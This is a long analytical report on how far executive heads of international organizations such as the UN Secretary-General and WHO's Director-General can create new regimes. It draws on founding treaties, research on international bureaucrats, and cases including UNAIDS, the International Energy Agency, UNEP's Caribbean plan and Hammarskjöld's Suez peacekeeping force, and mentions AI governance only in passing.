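# Can heads of international organizations create new regimes, and what does the record imply for AI?

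## What an executive head may do, and what counts as a new regime

International organizations such as the United Nations (UN) and the World Health Organization (WHO) are funded and governed by their member states, the governments that join them. A permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work under an executive head, who is called the secretary-general at the UN, the director-general at WHO, and the president or managing director elsewhere. Some executive heads have tried to do more than run what governments handed them, by pressing for treaties, starting programmes or helping to design new bodies. Whether an executive head can create a lasting arrangement among governments is an old question that is still current. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to develop a common framework for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) within a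 year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica (2026) reports.

### Who appoints the heads, and who pays

Under Article 97 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, where all members sit, appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the fifteen-member Security Council. A recommendation needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations*, Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey (2009), inspectors in the UN's oversight unit, compare the rules across UN organizations and point out that no other head faces such a veto. Specialized agencies such as WHO, which have their own founding treaties and budgets, elect their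 heads in their own governing bodies. The Secretary-General appoints the heads of most UN funds and programmes, usually after consulting their boards, and in most cases the Assembly confirms the choice.

A candidate for Secretary-General also needs a government to sponsor them, and that government can withdraw its support. The United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, the official record of the contest to succeed Guterres, shows that the Maldives nominated Virginia Gamba on 11 March 2026 and withdrew the nomination two weeks later.

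Executive heads serve short terms. In 2009, terms ranged from three years at the civil aviation agency to five at the UN and WHO, and most organizations allowed two in a row. A few heads had won third terms, including at the food and labour agencies, which then cut the limit to two. A head who wants to build something new therefore usually has eight to ten years and must win reappointment midway.

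The money comes from the same governments. Article 17 of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly approve the budget and divide the cost among the members, and Article 18 requires a two-thirds vote on budget matters. Under Article 19, a member whose debts reach two full years of contributions loses its Assembly vote, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. A government can therefore fall nearly two years behind without penalty under the Charter. WHO's members also share its expenses. WHO may take gifts, but its Assembly or Board must accept the donor's conditions, so even a head who finds a donor needs the consent of governments.

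### The powers in the founding texts

Article 97 of the Charter makes the Secretary-General the "chief administrative officer". Article 98 requires the Secretary-General to report annually to the Assembly and to perform any other functions that the Assembly, the Security Council and two other councils entrust to the office. Most of a Secretary-General's authority comes from mandates given under that last clause. A mandate is what the member states have formally authorized an organization or its head to do, and the governments that vote for one decide how broad it is.

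Article 99, by contrast, lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter "which in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security, without a request from any government. The inspectors treat this as the source of political functions that go beyond administration. Because the wording leaves the assessment to the office-holder, a Secretary-General could in principle raise a danger from AI in this way, but the Council may then do nothing.

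Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or take instructions from any government, and obliges governments not to try to influence them. Governments can still retaliate against a head who annoys them, because they control reappointment and the budget.

For the heads of agencies the details differ, and WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* is a useful case because it is unusually explicit. The Director-General serves "subject to the authority of the Board", a body of 34 people whom elected member states designate. Within that limit the post carries several rights to propose:

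- Article 55: the Director-General drafts the budget. The Board comments on the draft, and the Health Assembly, where every member has a vote, approves it.
- Article 28(i): the Director-General may draw an urgent matter to the Board's attention, and the Board may then authorize emergency steps or research.
- Article 38: the Director-General may propose new committees, which the Board may set up.
- Article 32: the Director-General is secretary of the Health Assembly, the Board, every committee and every conference that WHO convenes.

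The Board, not the Director-General, prepares the Health Assembly's agenda, and only the Assembly or the Board may call a conference. But the last right on the list matters more than it looks, because the Director-General's staff attend and keep the papers whenever health ministries negotiate at WHO.

WHO also has two ways of making rules. Under Article 19, the Health Assembly can adopt a convention (a treaty) by a two-thirds vote, but the convention applies only to members that accept it through their own national procedures. Article 20 requires each member to take action on acceptance within eighteen months and, if it has not accepted, to explain why. Under Article 21, the Assembly can adopt regulations in five technical fields, among them quarantine, the naming of diseases and the safety of medicines. Article 22 brings these into force for every member except those that reject them, or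 register reservations, within a set period. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by a regulation but not by a convention. Regulations are not listed among the questions that require a two-thirds vote, so a simple majority can pass one unless the Assembly decides otherwise.

Few international bodies have anything like Article 21, which lets an organization act much faster. But both powers belong to the assembled governments. The Director-General's formal role is to give notice and to receive acceptances and refusals.

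### What no head may do

An executive head cannot bind a state. Even the General Assembly, where governments vote, can only make recommendations to its members on most matters under Article 10; the main exception is dividing up the budget. A head also cannot levy money, but may ask governments, foundations or companies for voluntary gifts.

A head also cannot create an organization with states as its members, because each state has to join by its own act. Representatives of 61 states signed WHO's constitution in New York on 22 July 1946, but it took effect only in April 1948, once 26 UN members had become parties. Changing an existing organization can take longer. Amendments to WHO's constitution need a two-thirds vote of the Health Assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members, and one adopted in 1998 came into force in 2005. The Director-General's role is to send out the proposed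 text six months before the vote.

Heads still have softer tools. They can hire staff, publish reports, bring people together, draft texts, and speak in public. They can also find a willing host, as Guterres did when he made his November appeal at a summit that the UN and Barbados held jointly.

### Regimes and the forms they take

A regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies by which governments handle one problem together, whether or not it rests on a treaty. The regime for controlling epidemics at borders, for example, includes the quarantine regulations that WHO may adopt, the disease statistics that its members must supply, and the officials at WHO and in member governments who deal with each other when an outbreak begins. A new regime does not require a new organization, and a new organization may add little to how governments handle a problem.

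Regimes can rest on several kinds of arrangement, and an executive head's reach differs greatly from one to another.

| Form | Who creates it | What it can require of a state | What a head can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | States, each by its own consent | Legal duties, for the states that join | Suggest, draft and lobby |
| Treaty body | The states that write the treaty | Whatever the treaty provides, such as reports or inspections | Suggest, draft, sometimes supply the staff |
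| Subsidiary organ | An existing body, by a vote | Usually nothing binding | Propose it, then often staff it |
| Voluntary programme | Whoever agrees to take part | Only what the participant has promised | Start it, if someone pays |
| Practice | Officials and governments, by repeated conduct | Nothing in law at first, though expectations harden | Start it, if governments tolerate it |

Creating a subsidiary organ is the quickest formal route. Article 22 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to establish any such organ it thinks necessary for its work, and no parliament has to ratify the decision. The United Nations legal repertory on that article covers the Human Rights Council and the Peacebuilding Commission. A later Assembly can just as easily reshape or close what an earlier one set up.

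Practice is the hardest form to see because it may not be written down. The inspectors found a small example in the limits on terms of office. At the UN refugee agency, a statute or a formal decision limits the head to two terms. At the UN Development Programme no rule did so in 2009, but by established practice no head served more than two in a row. Only the refugee agency would have had to change a rule to abandon its limit.

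### Five questions for judging a new regime

Announcing a new body is easy, and many that exist on paper do little. To identify those that do more, this report applies its own test, the five questions below, to all the later cases.

1. Does it have a legal basis apart from the head? A treaty or an Assembly resolution counts. A head's speech or an internal memo does not.
2. Does it have its own money? A dependable income of its own counts for more than a donor's pledge or a share of a budget that governments reopen at regular intervals.
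3. Did it outlast the head? With terms as short as they are, a project that lives on one person's energy has an expiry date.
4. Do the most powerful states concerned take part? Which states these are depends on the problem. For a rule on some dangerous product, they are the main producers, however many other countries sign.
5. Would anyone change behaviour if it vanished? If governments and companies would carry on exactly as before, the regime was not doing much.

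A body that does well on these questions is a durable institution, meaning that it outlives its promoter and does work that governments rely on or comply with. A symbolic process meets and reports but changes little of what governments or companies do. Bodies often do well on one question and badly on another. A subsidiary organ may have a sound legal basis but no money, for example, and a voluntary fund may have plenty of money but little basis beyond goodwill. The fourth and fifth questions matter most, since a body can satisfy the first three and still be idle. The fifth is also the hardest to answer, because it depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe, and reasonable people will disagree about some of the cases.

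### Cox's claim

The founding texts allow executive heads to do little, but Robert Cox proposed in *The Executive Head* (1969) that the quality of their leadership "may prove to be the most critical single determinant" of how far international organizations grow in scope and authority. Cox was a scholar of international relations who worked at the International Labour Organization (ILO) from 1948 to 1972.

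The idea began with a comparison of two men, according to the summary in Cox and Sinclair's *The executive head* (1996), a reprint of the essay. Albert Thomas, the first head of the ILO, and Sir Eric Drummond, secretary-general of the League of Nations, had very different ideas of the job. The League failed in the late 1930s, while the ILO appeared to succeed. Drummond seems to have believed that Thomas would have failed at the League because of the nature of the post. Cox found more agreement that the ILO would have become a mere "technical information bureau" under Drummond's approach.

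This evidence is weak support for such a broad claim. The two men ran organizations with different tasks, and the League, unlike the ILO, had to deal with aggression by great powers. Cox also knew the ILO from the inside, and he acknowledged in a note how prominent it was in his article. He did qualify the claim with "may", and he called the essay a preliminary effort.

He did not think charm was enough, either. Wouters and Odermatt (2016), in *Individual Leadership in Guiding Change in Global Governance Institutions*, quote his view that a head's personal contribution lies partly in staying on top of the bureaucracy and partly in seeing clearly how conflicts and alliances among states affect the organization. On that reading, a good head spots what governments can be brought to accept, which leaves much of the power with governments. Wouters and Odermatt say more bluntly that member states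 have the power to drive change, and that a head who seems to have brought it about was still acting within their wishes. The two authors nonetheless argue that heads can guide reform, above all in a crisis.

Other scholars doubt that research should focus on the person. Mikkelsen (2023), in *The Role of the Executive Head in Inter-Governmental Organisations*, separates the office from its holder and draws on four factors that limit a head's influence, taken from the political scientists Bob Reinalda and Bertjan Verbeek. These are the room that member states allow, whether the organization can keep its image of impartiality, the stage at which it tries to influence a policy, and the individual's traits. Only the fourth concerns the person, though a skilful head can influence the second and third.

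The article *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations* notes how difficult it is to credit an outcome to one leader when heads differ so much in their powers and circumstances. Frequent diplomacy alone is weak evidence that a head changed an outcome. Cox quotes a later ILO head, Edward Phelan, who said that a Secretary-General's many consultations "decide nothing" and exert only a gentle influence, and Cox adds that such influence is not the same as getting a government to change its policy. It is fair to hold Cox's own claim to that demanding standard. A head who announces what the powerful governments already wanted does not support it. Better evidence comes from cases in which governments took up something they would otherwise have left alone, or in which two heads with similar powers got very different results.

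## Why governments let international officials help design new organizations

Cox started from two careers, but there is larger-scale evidence on the staff who work under executive heads. Tana Johnson, a political scientist, randomly sampled 180 intergovernmental organizations from the 2008 *Yearbook of International Organizations* and looked up how each one began. In "The Making of Global Governance," the opening chapter of her book *Organizational Progeny* (2014), she reports that officials of existing organizations took part in creating 65 percent of them. Before 1945, governments created organizations without such officials. Officials took part in about 40 percent of the foundings of 1945–1949, and in roughly 55 to 80 percent in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s.

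International officials take part in creating new organizations, but "taking part" can mean very little, so the evidence does not show that officials now make most international organizations.

### How much the officials did

*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen 2012) sorts the 180 organizations by how deeply officials were involved in creating them. Governments created 65 alone. For another 81, officials supplied only information and administrative help while governments negotiated. Officials of an existing organization had input into the design of the remaining 34, so there is clear evidence of design influence for 19 percent of the sample.

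That 19 percent is probably too low. Johnson and Urpelainen worked from the yearbook's short founding histories, which they checked against websites and UN registers. They assumed that officials had only given support wherever these sources mentioned their involvement without describing it. Some of the 81 probably belong in the higher group. The true share is between 19 and 64 percent, and the data do not narrow it further.

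The sample also contains only organizations that still existed in 2008. If bodies that officials helped design last longer than others, perhaps because governments find them harder to close, the sample overstates officials' share of foundings in earlier decades; if they close sooner, it understates that share. The sample omits bodies that the yearbook's editors classed as internal to another organization, such as committees, which are often the easiest bodies for a head to get created. The figures also measure the involvement of staff rather than heads, and a secretariat can be busy while its head takes no interest, so they cannot show whether Cox was right about leadership.

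### What governments lack

Johnson and Urpelainen think governments let international officials help because governments often do not know how to design an organization that will work. They may lack scientific knowledge or practical knowledge, such as how to run programmes in a hundred countries at once. To test this, Johnson and Urpelainen searched each organization's description, treating "satellite", "research" or "data" as signs of a highly technical body and "forum", "minister" or "parliament" as signs of a meeting place for governments.

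| Type of organization | Governments alone | Officials in support | Officials with design input | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting place | 25 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Ordinary | 31 | 46 | 25 | 102 |
| Highly technical | 9 | 22 | 8 | 39 |

Governments built 64 percent of the meeting places alone but only 23 percent of the technical bodies, which fits the argument. But officials had design input in 21 percent of the technical bodies and 25 percent of the ordinary ones, so outside the meeting places, more technical work did not bring them more influence. When Johnson and Urpelainen compared organizations of similar date and subject, those with design input scored only 0.16 higher on a 0-to-2 scale of expertise, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. When they also counted support roles, the difference was 0.45 and much more statistically significant.

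The word search is also crude, and it put the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion meeting, among the highly technical bodies. *Looking beyond States* (Johnson, 2013) analyzes the data separately and reaches a similar conclusion about expertise. It also finds that officials have more opportunities when the subject is far from "high politics", meaning matters of state security and survival.

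### The model

Johnson and Urpelainen use a principal–agent model, in which one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows more and has slightly different aims. The usual result is that the principal allows the agent less discretion the more their aims differ. The creation of the UN's AIDS programme seemed to break this rule, because governments let officials who had opposed the programme design it.

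First, a shock such as an epidemic or an oil embargo creates a problem that no existing organization handles well. A leading government, or a coalition that acts as one, then has three options. It can leave things as they are, design a new organization alone and risk building one that does not work, or ask officials of an existing organization to design it and choose how much discretion to give them. If it asks the officials, they decide whether to put in real effort, and nothing changes if they don't. Effort takes time from their other work, and they give up more by making it if the new organization will absorb their own programmes.

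Giving international officials discretion lets a government draw on their knowledge. It also rewards the officials for their work, because they can shape the new body partly to their own liking.

How much reward the officials need depends on what they want. "Conservative" officials want to move in the same direction as the government but less far, while "revisionist" officials want to go further. No bargain is possible with officials who want to move the opposite way. Revisionists dislike the present situation so much that they will do the work anyway, so the government can safely restrict them, and it restricts them more the more radical they are. Conservative officials with little to lose also get less room as their views diverge from the government's. But conservative officials who find the work burdensome may prefer to do nothing, so the government has to offer them more room the closer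 they are to being content with the present situation.

### A worked example

The payoffs in the paper's formal appendix allow a numerical check of this. In an example, the possible designs lie on a line, with the government's ideal at 0 and the present situation at 3. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal, so the government's loss from doing nothing is 9.

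Any new design also misses its target by an unpredictable amount, equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6. Only officials who do the work can discover this error in time to correct it. A government that builds alone aims at 0 but can't correct the error, so its average loss is 6²/3 = 12, and it would rather do nothing.

If it brings in officials, it lets them adjust the design by up to *d* in either direction. A larger *d* corrects more errors but also lets the officials steer towards their own ideal, *b*. With the size of the possible error written as *R* (here 6), the government's average loss is

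[(*R* − *d*)³ + 3*db*²] / 3*R*

for any *d* up to *R* − *b*, and it is smallest when *d* = *R* − *b*. For officials whose ideal is 1, the best *d* is 5 and the government's loss falls to 0.89.

The officials will accept only if their average loss from the outcome, plus their loss from the effort, is no more than (3 − *b*)², their loss from leaving things alone. The table gives the smallest *d* they will accept, or the government's preferred *d* if that is larger.

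| Officials' ideal (*b*) | Their loss if nothing changes | *d* when effort costs 0.5 | *d* when effort costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 5.42 |

When effort causes officials only a small loss, their discretion falls steadily as their ideal moves away from the government's. When effort causes a large loss, discretion falls and then rises. In the bottom row, officials with *d* = 4.5 would lose 0.75 from the outcome and 2 from the effort, for a total of 2.75, but they would lose only 2.25 by doing nothing. They agree only when their loss from the outcome drops to 0.25, which requires a *d* of 5.42. The extra discretion raises the government's loss from 1.88 to 1.96, which it accepts because the alternative is a loss of 9.

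This reproduces the paper's main result, although the appendix contains two slips that don't affect the conclusion. It gives the loss from building alone as *R*³/4, but its own formula with *d* = 0 yields *R*²/3. The formal statement of the result also has the direction reversed, though the proof has it right.

The effect can also be narrow. In the example, with effort at 2, discretion rises only while the officials' ideal lies between about 1.39 and 1.59. Above that range, no amount of discretion will persuade them to act, and the present situation survives. Revisionists never need extra discretion to persuade them. Officials with an ideal of −1.5 would lose 20.25 from inaction, so the government can hold them to 4.5 and still get their work.

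In variations on their model, Johnson and Urpelainen find that a government choosing between two rival secretariats picks the one whose views are closer to its own. If it needs several secretariats at once, the terms required to win over the most reluctant one apply to all. If an existing organization can serve as a template, the officials' knowledge is less useful and they get less leeway.

### UNAIDS: six opponents become the designers

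Governments relied on WHO's AIDS programme because many of them knew little about the disease and found its links to sex and drug use awkward to discuss. Halfdan Mahler, WHO's Director-General, set up the programme in 1986 under the American physician Jonathan Mann. It reported directly to Mahler and could raise its own money. In 1987 it collected $37 million and brought together health ministers from more than 110 countries. The UN General Assembly named WHO the lead agency on AIDS that same year. By 1990 the programme had agreements with 155 of WHO's 166 members.

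Five other organizations then started AIDS programmes: the UN's agencies for children, development, population and education, and the World Bank. Donor governments, several of them in recession, grew tired of paying for six programmes. By 1993 the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States wanted one body to take over the work. All six secretariats opposed this, since each would lose control of its programme.

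The donors first threatened to cut off funding. Johnson and Urpelainen argue that the threat was hollow, because the agencies held the contacts and experience that any new body would need, and could withhold them. So the donors let the six agencies design it. According to the United Nations (1995) record of an Economic and Social Council meeting, Council resolution 1994/24 turned a working group of the agencies into a Committee of Cosponsoring Organizations, and a transition team from all six spent months preparing. The committee agreed to recommend Peter Piot, a Belgian doctor then at WHO, as the first executive director.

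The agencies sponsoring the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), which opened in 1996, originally wanted to pick its board themselves. The final design gave them less control but was still unusual. On the board, 22 seats rotate among governments, and each sponsoring agency has a permanent seat. Non-governmental organizations hold five more seats, a first for a UN governing board, but are not full voting members. A Swedish diplomat called the arrangement a compromise, and a Dutch official complained that the agencies' staff had been "too powerful".

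These remarks come from the programme's official history, which draws largely on the accounts of more than 150 people (UNAIDS 2008), so the quotations are recollections from people with a stake in the story. Two other facts weaken the case as a test of the model. The agencies came close to preferring no change, which is where the model predicts that bargaining fails. They also joined partly because they expected the donors to go ahead without them, whereas the basic model assumes that nothing happens if officials refuse. The case fits better with a variant in the appendix, in which the government would build alone after a refusal. In that variant, too, the government has to offer more room as the officials' costs rise.

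### The International Energy Agency: officials who agreed

In late 1973 Arab oil producers banned exports to the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch and others asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to release oil from a stockpile it administered. The release needed unanimous consent, and France and Britain withheld theirs. Governments then each scrambled to buy oil on their own, which pushed the price up. They could not drop the unanimity rule, because changing it also required unanimity.

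The OECD's Secretary-General, Emiel van Lennep, and his staff had been discussing a stronger energy body since earlier that year. They argued that building on an existing organization would be faster than starting a new one and would look less provocative to the Arab states. The United States was the natural leader, but it was distracted by Watergate and had recently dismantled the office that planned for such emergencies. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, invited OECD staff and officials from 13 countries to a conference in Washington in February 1974. Between March and November, OECD staff and 17 of the organization's 24 members designed the International Energy Agency, without France.

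The new agency took nothing away from the OECD, so OECD staff had little to lose by helping. The OECD's Secretary-General also gained the permanent right to nominate the agency's executive director. The agency decides by majority vote, which removed the obstacle that had blocked the OECD.

Johnson and Urpelainen treat these officials as conservatives with low costs. That label is debatable, because the staff saw the need for a stronger body before most governments did. The case is only modest evidence of influence, because governments in a crisis wanted the agency and would probably have built something like it anyway. The officials' influence is clearest in details such as the right to nominate.

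### The Caribbean: officials who wanted more

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began work in 1972 and within four years launched a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, bringing Arab states and Israel into the same agreement. Its executive director, the Egyptian microbiologist Mostafa Tolba, and his staff wanted similar plans for every region. In 1979 they drew attention to a huge oil-well spill in the Gulf of Mexico and to untreated sewage in the Caribbean. The region's developing countries asked for help, and UNEP drafted an action plan with more than 60 projects. Experts appointed by the governments revised it, and 23 of 27 states adopted it in early 1981.

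The United States accepted that the region needed a programme but distrusted the people designing it. It paid about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, and the new Reagan administration proposed to stop paying. James Buckley, an under-secretary of state, said the aim was to stop UNEP from going beyond its assigned role as a catalyst. The administration eventually cut the funding but didn't end it, and the United States and other governments examined the staff's proposals closely. In 1983 the United States and 12 other countries signed a convention that lacked the specific targets and standards UNEP's staff had wanted.

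This case fits the model best of the three, because the government that held the money said openly why it was tightening control. But the cuts may not explain the missing targets. The Reagan administration was cutting spending broadly, and it could have refused to sign a stricter text even if UNEP's budget had been left intact. Tolba called the result "a long stride in the right direction". The programme was still running in 2008, when it appeared in the random sample.

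### Where the argument stops applying

Johnson and Urpelainen say that their model does not apply where opponents of a new organization can block its supporters. France could not stop the other oil importers from moving their cooperation elsewhere. If it could have, offering OECD staff discretion would not have helped, because the obstacle would have been France.

Johnson's book adds that officials have less influence when the subject is high politics, a limit directly relevant to advanced AI, and when a small group of capable governments already knows what it wants. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is an example of the second case. In the late 1980s the United States led a few wealthy democracies in building it around methods that the US Treasury had already worked out. Interpol and the International Monetary Fund had staff with relevant expertise,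 but they had essentially no part in the design, and governments kept tight control of the organization.

Johnson estimates that high-politics bodies make up 13 percent of her sample and general cooperation bodies, which mix sensitive and routine subjects, another 12 percent. She counts energy as high politics, so the International Energy Agency is an exception to her rule. These shares are a poor guide to how much the exclusion of officials matters, because the organizations most important to powerful governments may be few but are the ones those governments are most likely to exclude officials from.

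### Insulation and its price

Johnson argues that when officials do help design a new body, they use the chance to insulate it, through features such as independent funding or the absence of vetoes that make it hard for single governments to control. She looks at four features: who supplies the money, how often governments meet to check on the work, whether one government can block a decision, and whether only government officials may sit as delegates. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby 2015), a review of her book, cites her estimate that governments are 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year when officials designed the organization with little or no input from governments.

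Insulating an organization from government control has drawbacks for governments beyond the loss of a vote. A government that wants to change course has to spend more money and diplomatic effort to do it. Insulation meant to protect one task also protects whatever else the staff take up. It is hard to reverse, because governments need some control over the organization to regain the control they gave up. When the United States wanted a new chair for the UN's climate panel in 2002, it had to send diplomats abroad to campaign for one. Its candidate won and soon criticized American environmental policy.

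Governments benefit from giving officials some independence, because an organization that any member can stop at will is not much use as a neutral source of data or as a referee. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, goes further and welcomes the competition between officials and governments, arguing that governments look after the people inside their own borders while officials tend to focus on a particular problem. She acknowledges a drawback for democracy, since voters are already far removed from international organizations and become more so when the staff of one organization design the next.

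Insulation is weakest where money is concerned, as UNAIDS recently showed. Cullinan (2026), in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*, reports that the UN Secretary-General proposed closing the programme by the end of 2026 to save money. On 26 October 2026 its board, which the six agencies had designed thirty years earlier, overruled him and chose to turn the programme into a smaller "hub". But the programme had already cut its staff from 608 to 294. Permanent seats for agencies and activists could help it survive, but could not make donors fund it.

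### Could governments have refused?

A sceptic can accept the facts of these cases and still argue that officials had only the influence governments gave them. Donors demanded a single AIDS programme and then chose to let the agencies design it. Kissinger invited the OECD's staff to Washington. When the United States disliked what UNEP was doing, it cut the budget and got a weaker convention. Busby makes the same argument against Johnson's claim that governments are "losing control", noting that powerful governments can withhold money from an organization, take the issue to another forum, or replace the staff and the rules.

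The objection is right about who decides whether a new organization exists, but it is less convincing about how that organization is designed. The donors could have refused the agencies' terms on AIDS, but they expected that a body built over the agencies' resistance would fail, so refusing would have meant giving up what they wanted. The seats for agencies and activists on the UNAIDS board are better evidence of the officials' influence than the programme's existence, because the donors had not set out to create those seats.

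Two other cases in Johnson's book are harder for the sceptic to explain, because officials were campaigning long before governments invited them to help. Staff of the UN's food agency proposed a World Food Board in the late 1940s and failed. They kept publishing plans and courting allies, and successfully lobbied to move their headquarters from Washington to Rome, further from American officials. By the time governments asked them for a proposal, they had been promoting one for years, and the World Food Programme followed in the 1960s. UN officials David Owen and Hans Singer encouraged poor countries to use their numbers in the General Assembly to demand a development agency that rich countries had turned down. The UN Development Programme opened in 1966.

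Both campaigns took well over a decade, longer than most heads serve. They are also a biased sample, because Johnson picked these cases from prominent organizations that officials had helped to create. Failed campaigns are therefore mostly missing, and the World Food Board is the only outright failure among the cases. The number of other proposals that never got beyond a secretariat is unknown.

Governments have also adapted. Johnson herself points out that wealthy countries increasingly give the UN and the World Bank voluntary money earmarked for particular purposes. This lets a government decline to fund decisions it dislikes, even when it cannot veto them.

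## Acting before the rules exist: Hammarskjöld and UN peacekeeping

In most of the cases so far, governments had agreed that they needed a new organization before officials helped design it. UN peacekeeping, by contrast, was improvised during a war. The Charter does not mention it, as the article *Fifty unforseen years* points out. The Charter's drafters expected the Security Council to enforce peace with troops that members would promise in advance under Article 43, but members never made those agreements. Peacekeeping filled part of the gap. Soldiers from uninvolved countries, under UN command, stand between armies that have agreed to stop fighting. Dag Hammarskjöld, a Swedish economist and civil servant who had been Secretary-General since 1953, organized the first such force within days in November 1956.

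### The Suez crisis, day by day

According to the UN peacekeeping department's history of the force, Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company in July 1956, and Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October in cooperation with Britain and France. The next day, Britain and France told both armies to move back from the canal and asked Egypt to let Anglo-French troops in to separate them. They vetoed a US draft resolution in the Security Council calling on Israel to withdraw, and on 31 October they began bombing Egypt.

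The Council then passed the matter to the General Assembly under "Uniting for peace", a 1950 procedure for when a veto blocks the Council. The Assembly, where no state has a veto, opened its first emergency special session on 1 November. Early on 2 November it adopted, by 64 votes to 5, a US resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Canada abstained, and its foreign minister, Lester Pearson, complained that the text included no steps towards a settlement. He had already talked at length with Hammarskjöld about a UN police force.

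On 4 November the Assembly adopted Pearson's draft by 57 votes to none, with 19 abstentions. The resolution gave Hammarskjöld 48 hours to submit a plan for setting up a force "with the consent of the nations concerned". He sent in a first report the same day, recommending that the Assembly set up a command immediately and settle the details later.

The Assembly did so on 5 November. It appointed E.L.M. Burns, the Canadian general who led the UN's truce observers in the Middle East, and let him recruit officers from that group. Britain and France announced that they would stop fighting once Egypt and Israel accepted an international force. Hammarskjöld replied that the conditions seemed to be met, since a command was in place and Egypt and Israel were willing to cease fire.

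His second report, on 6 November, explained how the force would work. Britain and France ordered their troops to cease fire at midnight. On 7 November the Assembly approved the report by 64 votes to none, and this time Britain and France voted in favour. Burns's officers reached Egypt on 12 November, and the first troops of the UN Emergency Force followed on 15 November.

### What Hammarskjöld designed and what governments supplied

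The UN's history credits Pearson with the idea of peacekeeping and Hammarskjöld with putting it into practice. The dated resolutions and reports show more precisely who contributed what.

| Feature | Where it came from | Hammarskjöld's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A UN force | Pearson's draft | Wrote the plan |
| Consent | Pearson's draft | Negotiated with Egypt what consent meant |
| UN command | Hammarskjöld's first report | Proposed it |
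| No troops from permanent members of the Council | Hammarskjöld's first report | Proposed it, and also kept out states with a special interest in the conflict |
| No attempt to change the military balance | Hammarskjöld's second report | Proposed it |
| Firing only in self-defence | Practice in the field | Inferred it from the limits of his mandate |
| Troops and transport | Governments | Chose the mix |

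Hammarskjöld's second report described two alternatives to a force under UN command. The UN could ask a country or group of countries to run the force, as in the Korean War, or a group of nations could set one up and work out its link to the UN afterwards. Hammarskjöld thought neither would be as independent of national policies. He noted that the Assembly had already chosen a UN command on 5 November, but it had done so on his recommendation. Britain and France had presented their invasion as a way to separate the armies, but the ban on permanent members' troops kept them out of the UN force that did so.

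The requirement of consent came from Pearson's text, and the Assembly could hardly have left it out, since it cannot order a state to accept foreign soldiers. Egypt wanted to know what would happen if it changed its mind. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that the force could not then stay, but he tried to make withdrawing consent harder to justify. Jewish Virtual Library's *Memo on UNEF in Sinai* reproduces a message of 12 November in which he recorded his view that Egypt's reasons for consenting would hold until the force had finished its task. In Cairo a few days later, he and President Nasser agreed on a vaguer formula. Egypt would be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the Assembly's resolution, and the UN was willing to keep the force there until its task was complete. Hammarskjöld reported the agreement to the Assembly, and no government objected.

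Governments supplied all the troops and material the force needed. Within about a month, 24 had offered troops, and Hammarskjöld accepted contingents from ten. The United States helped with the airlift, and Italy lent an airport near Naples. The force reached its planned 6,000 men in February 1957. Israel refused to have it on Israeli territory, so it patrolled only the Egyptian side of the border.

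### Turning one force into a set of rules

In October 1958 Hammarskjöld published the United Nations' *Summary study of the experience derived from the establishment and operation* (1958), which drew general rules from the force's first two years:

- The UN may station troops only where the host government consents, and may use only troops that governments volunteer.
- The UN chooses the contingents, but takes the host's views seriously and excludes permanent members and interested states.
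- The troops do not take part in internal conflicts or impose a political solution.
- They may answer an armed attack, but may never take the initiative in using force.
- The operation answers to the Assembly or the Security Council and works through the Secretariat.
- Soldiers accused of crimes face the courts of their own country.

The study also limited the powers of Hammarskjöld's own office. Only the Assembly or the Council could decide on an operation, and the Secretary-General needed explicit authorization from one of them before asking governments for troops. He had come close to exceeding these limits three months earlier. When the Soviet Union vetoed a proposal to strengthen a UN observer group in Lebanon, he told the Council that he would enlarge it anyway and accept the consequences if members disapproved. Nobody stopped him, and the group grew from about 200 observers to nearly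 600 by November. But the Council had already approved the mission, and expanding it was a much smaller step than starting one.

The study had suggested that the Assembly endorse its principles. But according to the United Nations record of a committee meeting on 5 November 1958, Hammarskjöld told delegates that they need take no action. Nobody asked to speak, and the meeting closed after fifteen minutes. Governments therefore neither adopted nor rejected his rules. A vote would probably have revived the Soviet complaint of 1956 that the force violated the Charter. Sloan (2011) treats the study as the first statement of the foundations of classical peacekeeping.

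Hammarskjöld warned against copying the Emergency Force at Suez too freely. It stood between regular armies that had agreed to a ceasefire, mostly in thinly populated areas. In Lebanon, he wrote, a force would probably have become a party to internal conflicts.

### The Congo

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened without the Congolese government's permission, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga had declared independence. The government asked the UN for military help. Hammarskjöld convened the Security Council under Article 99, and on 14 July it authorized him to provide that help, with both superpowers voting in favour. The first UN troops landed the next day, and the force eventually grew to almost 20,000.

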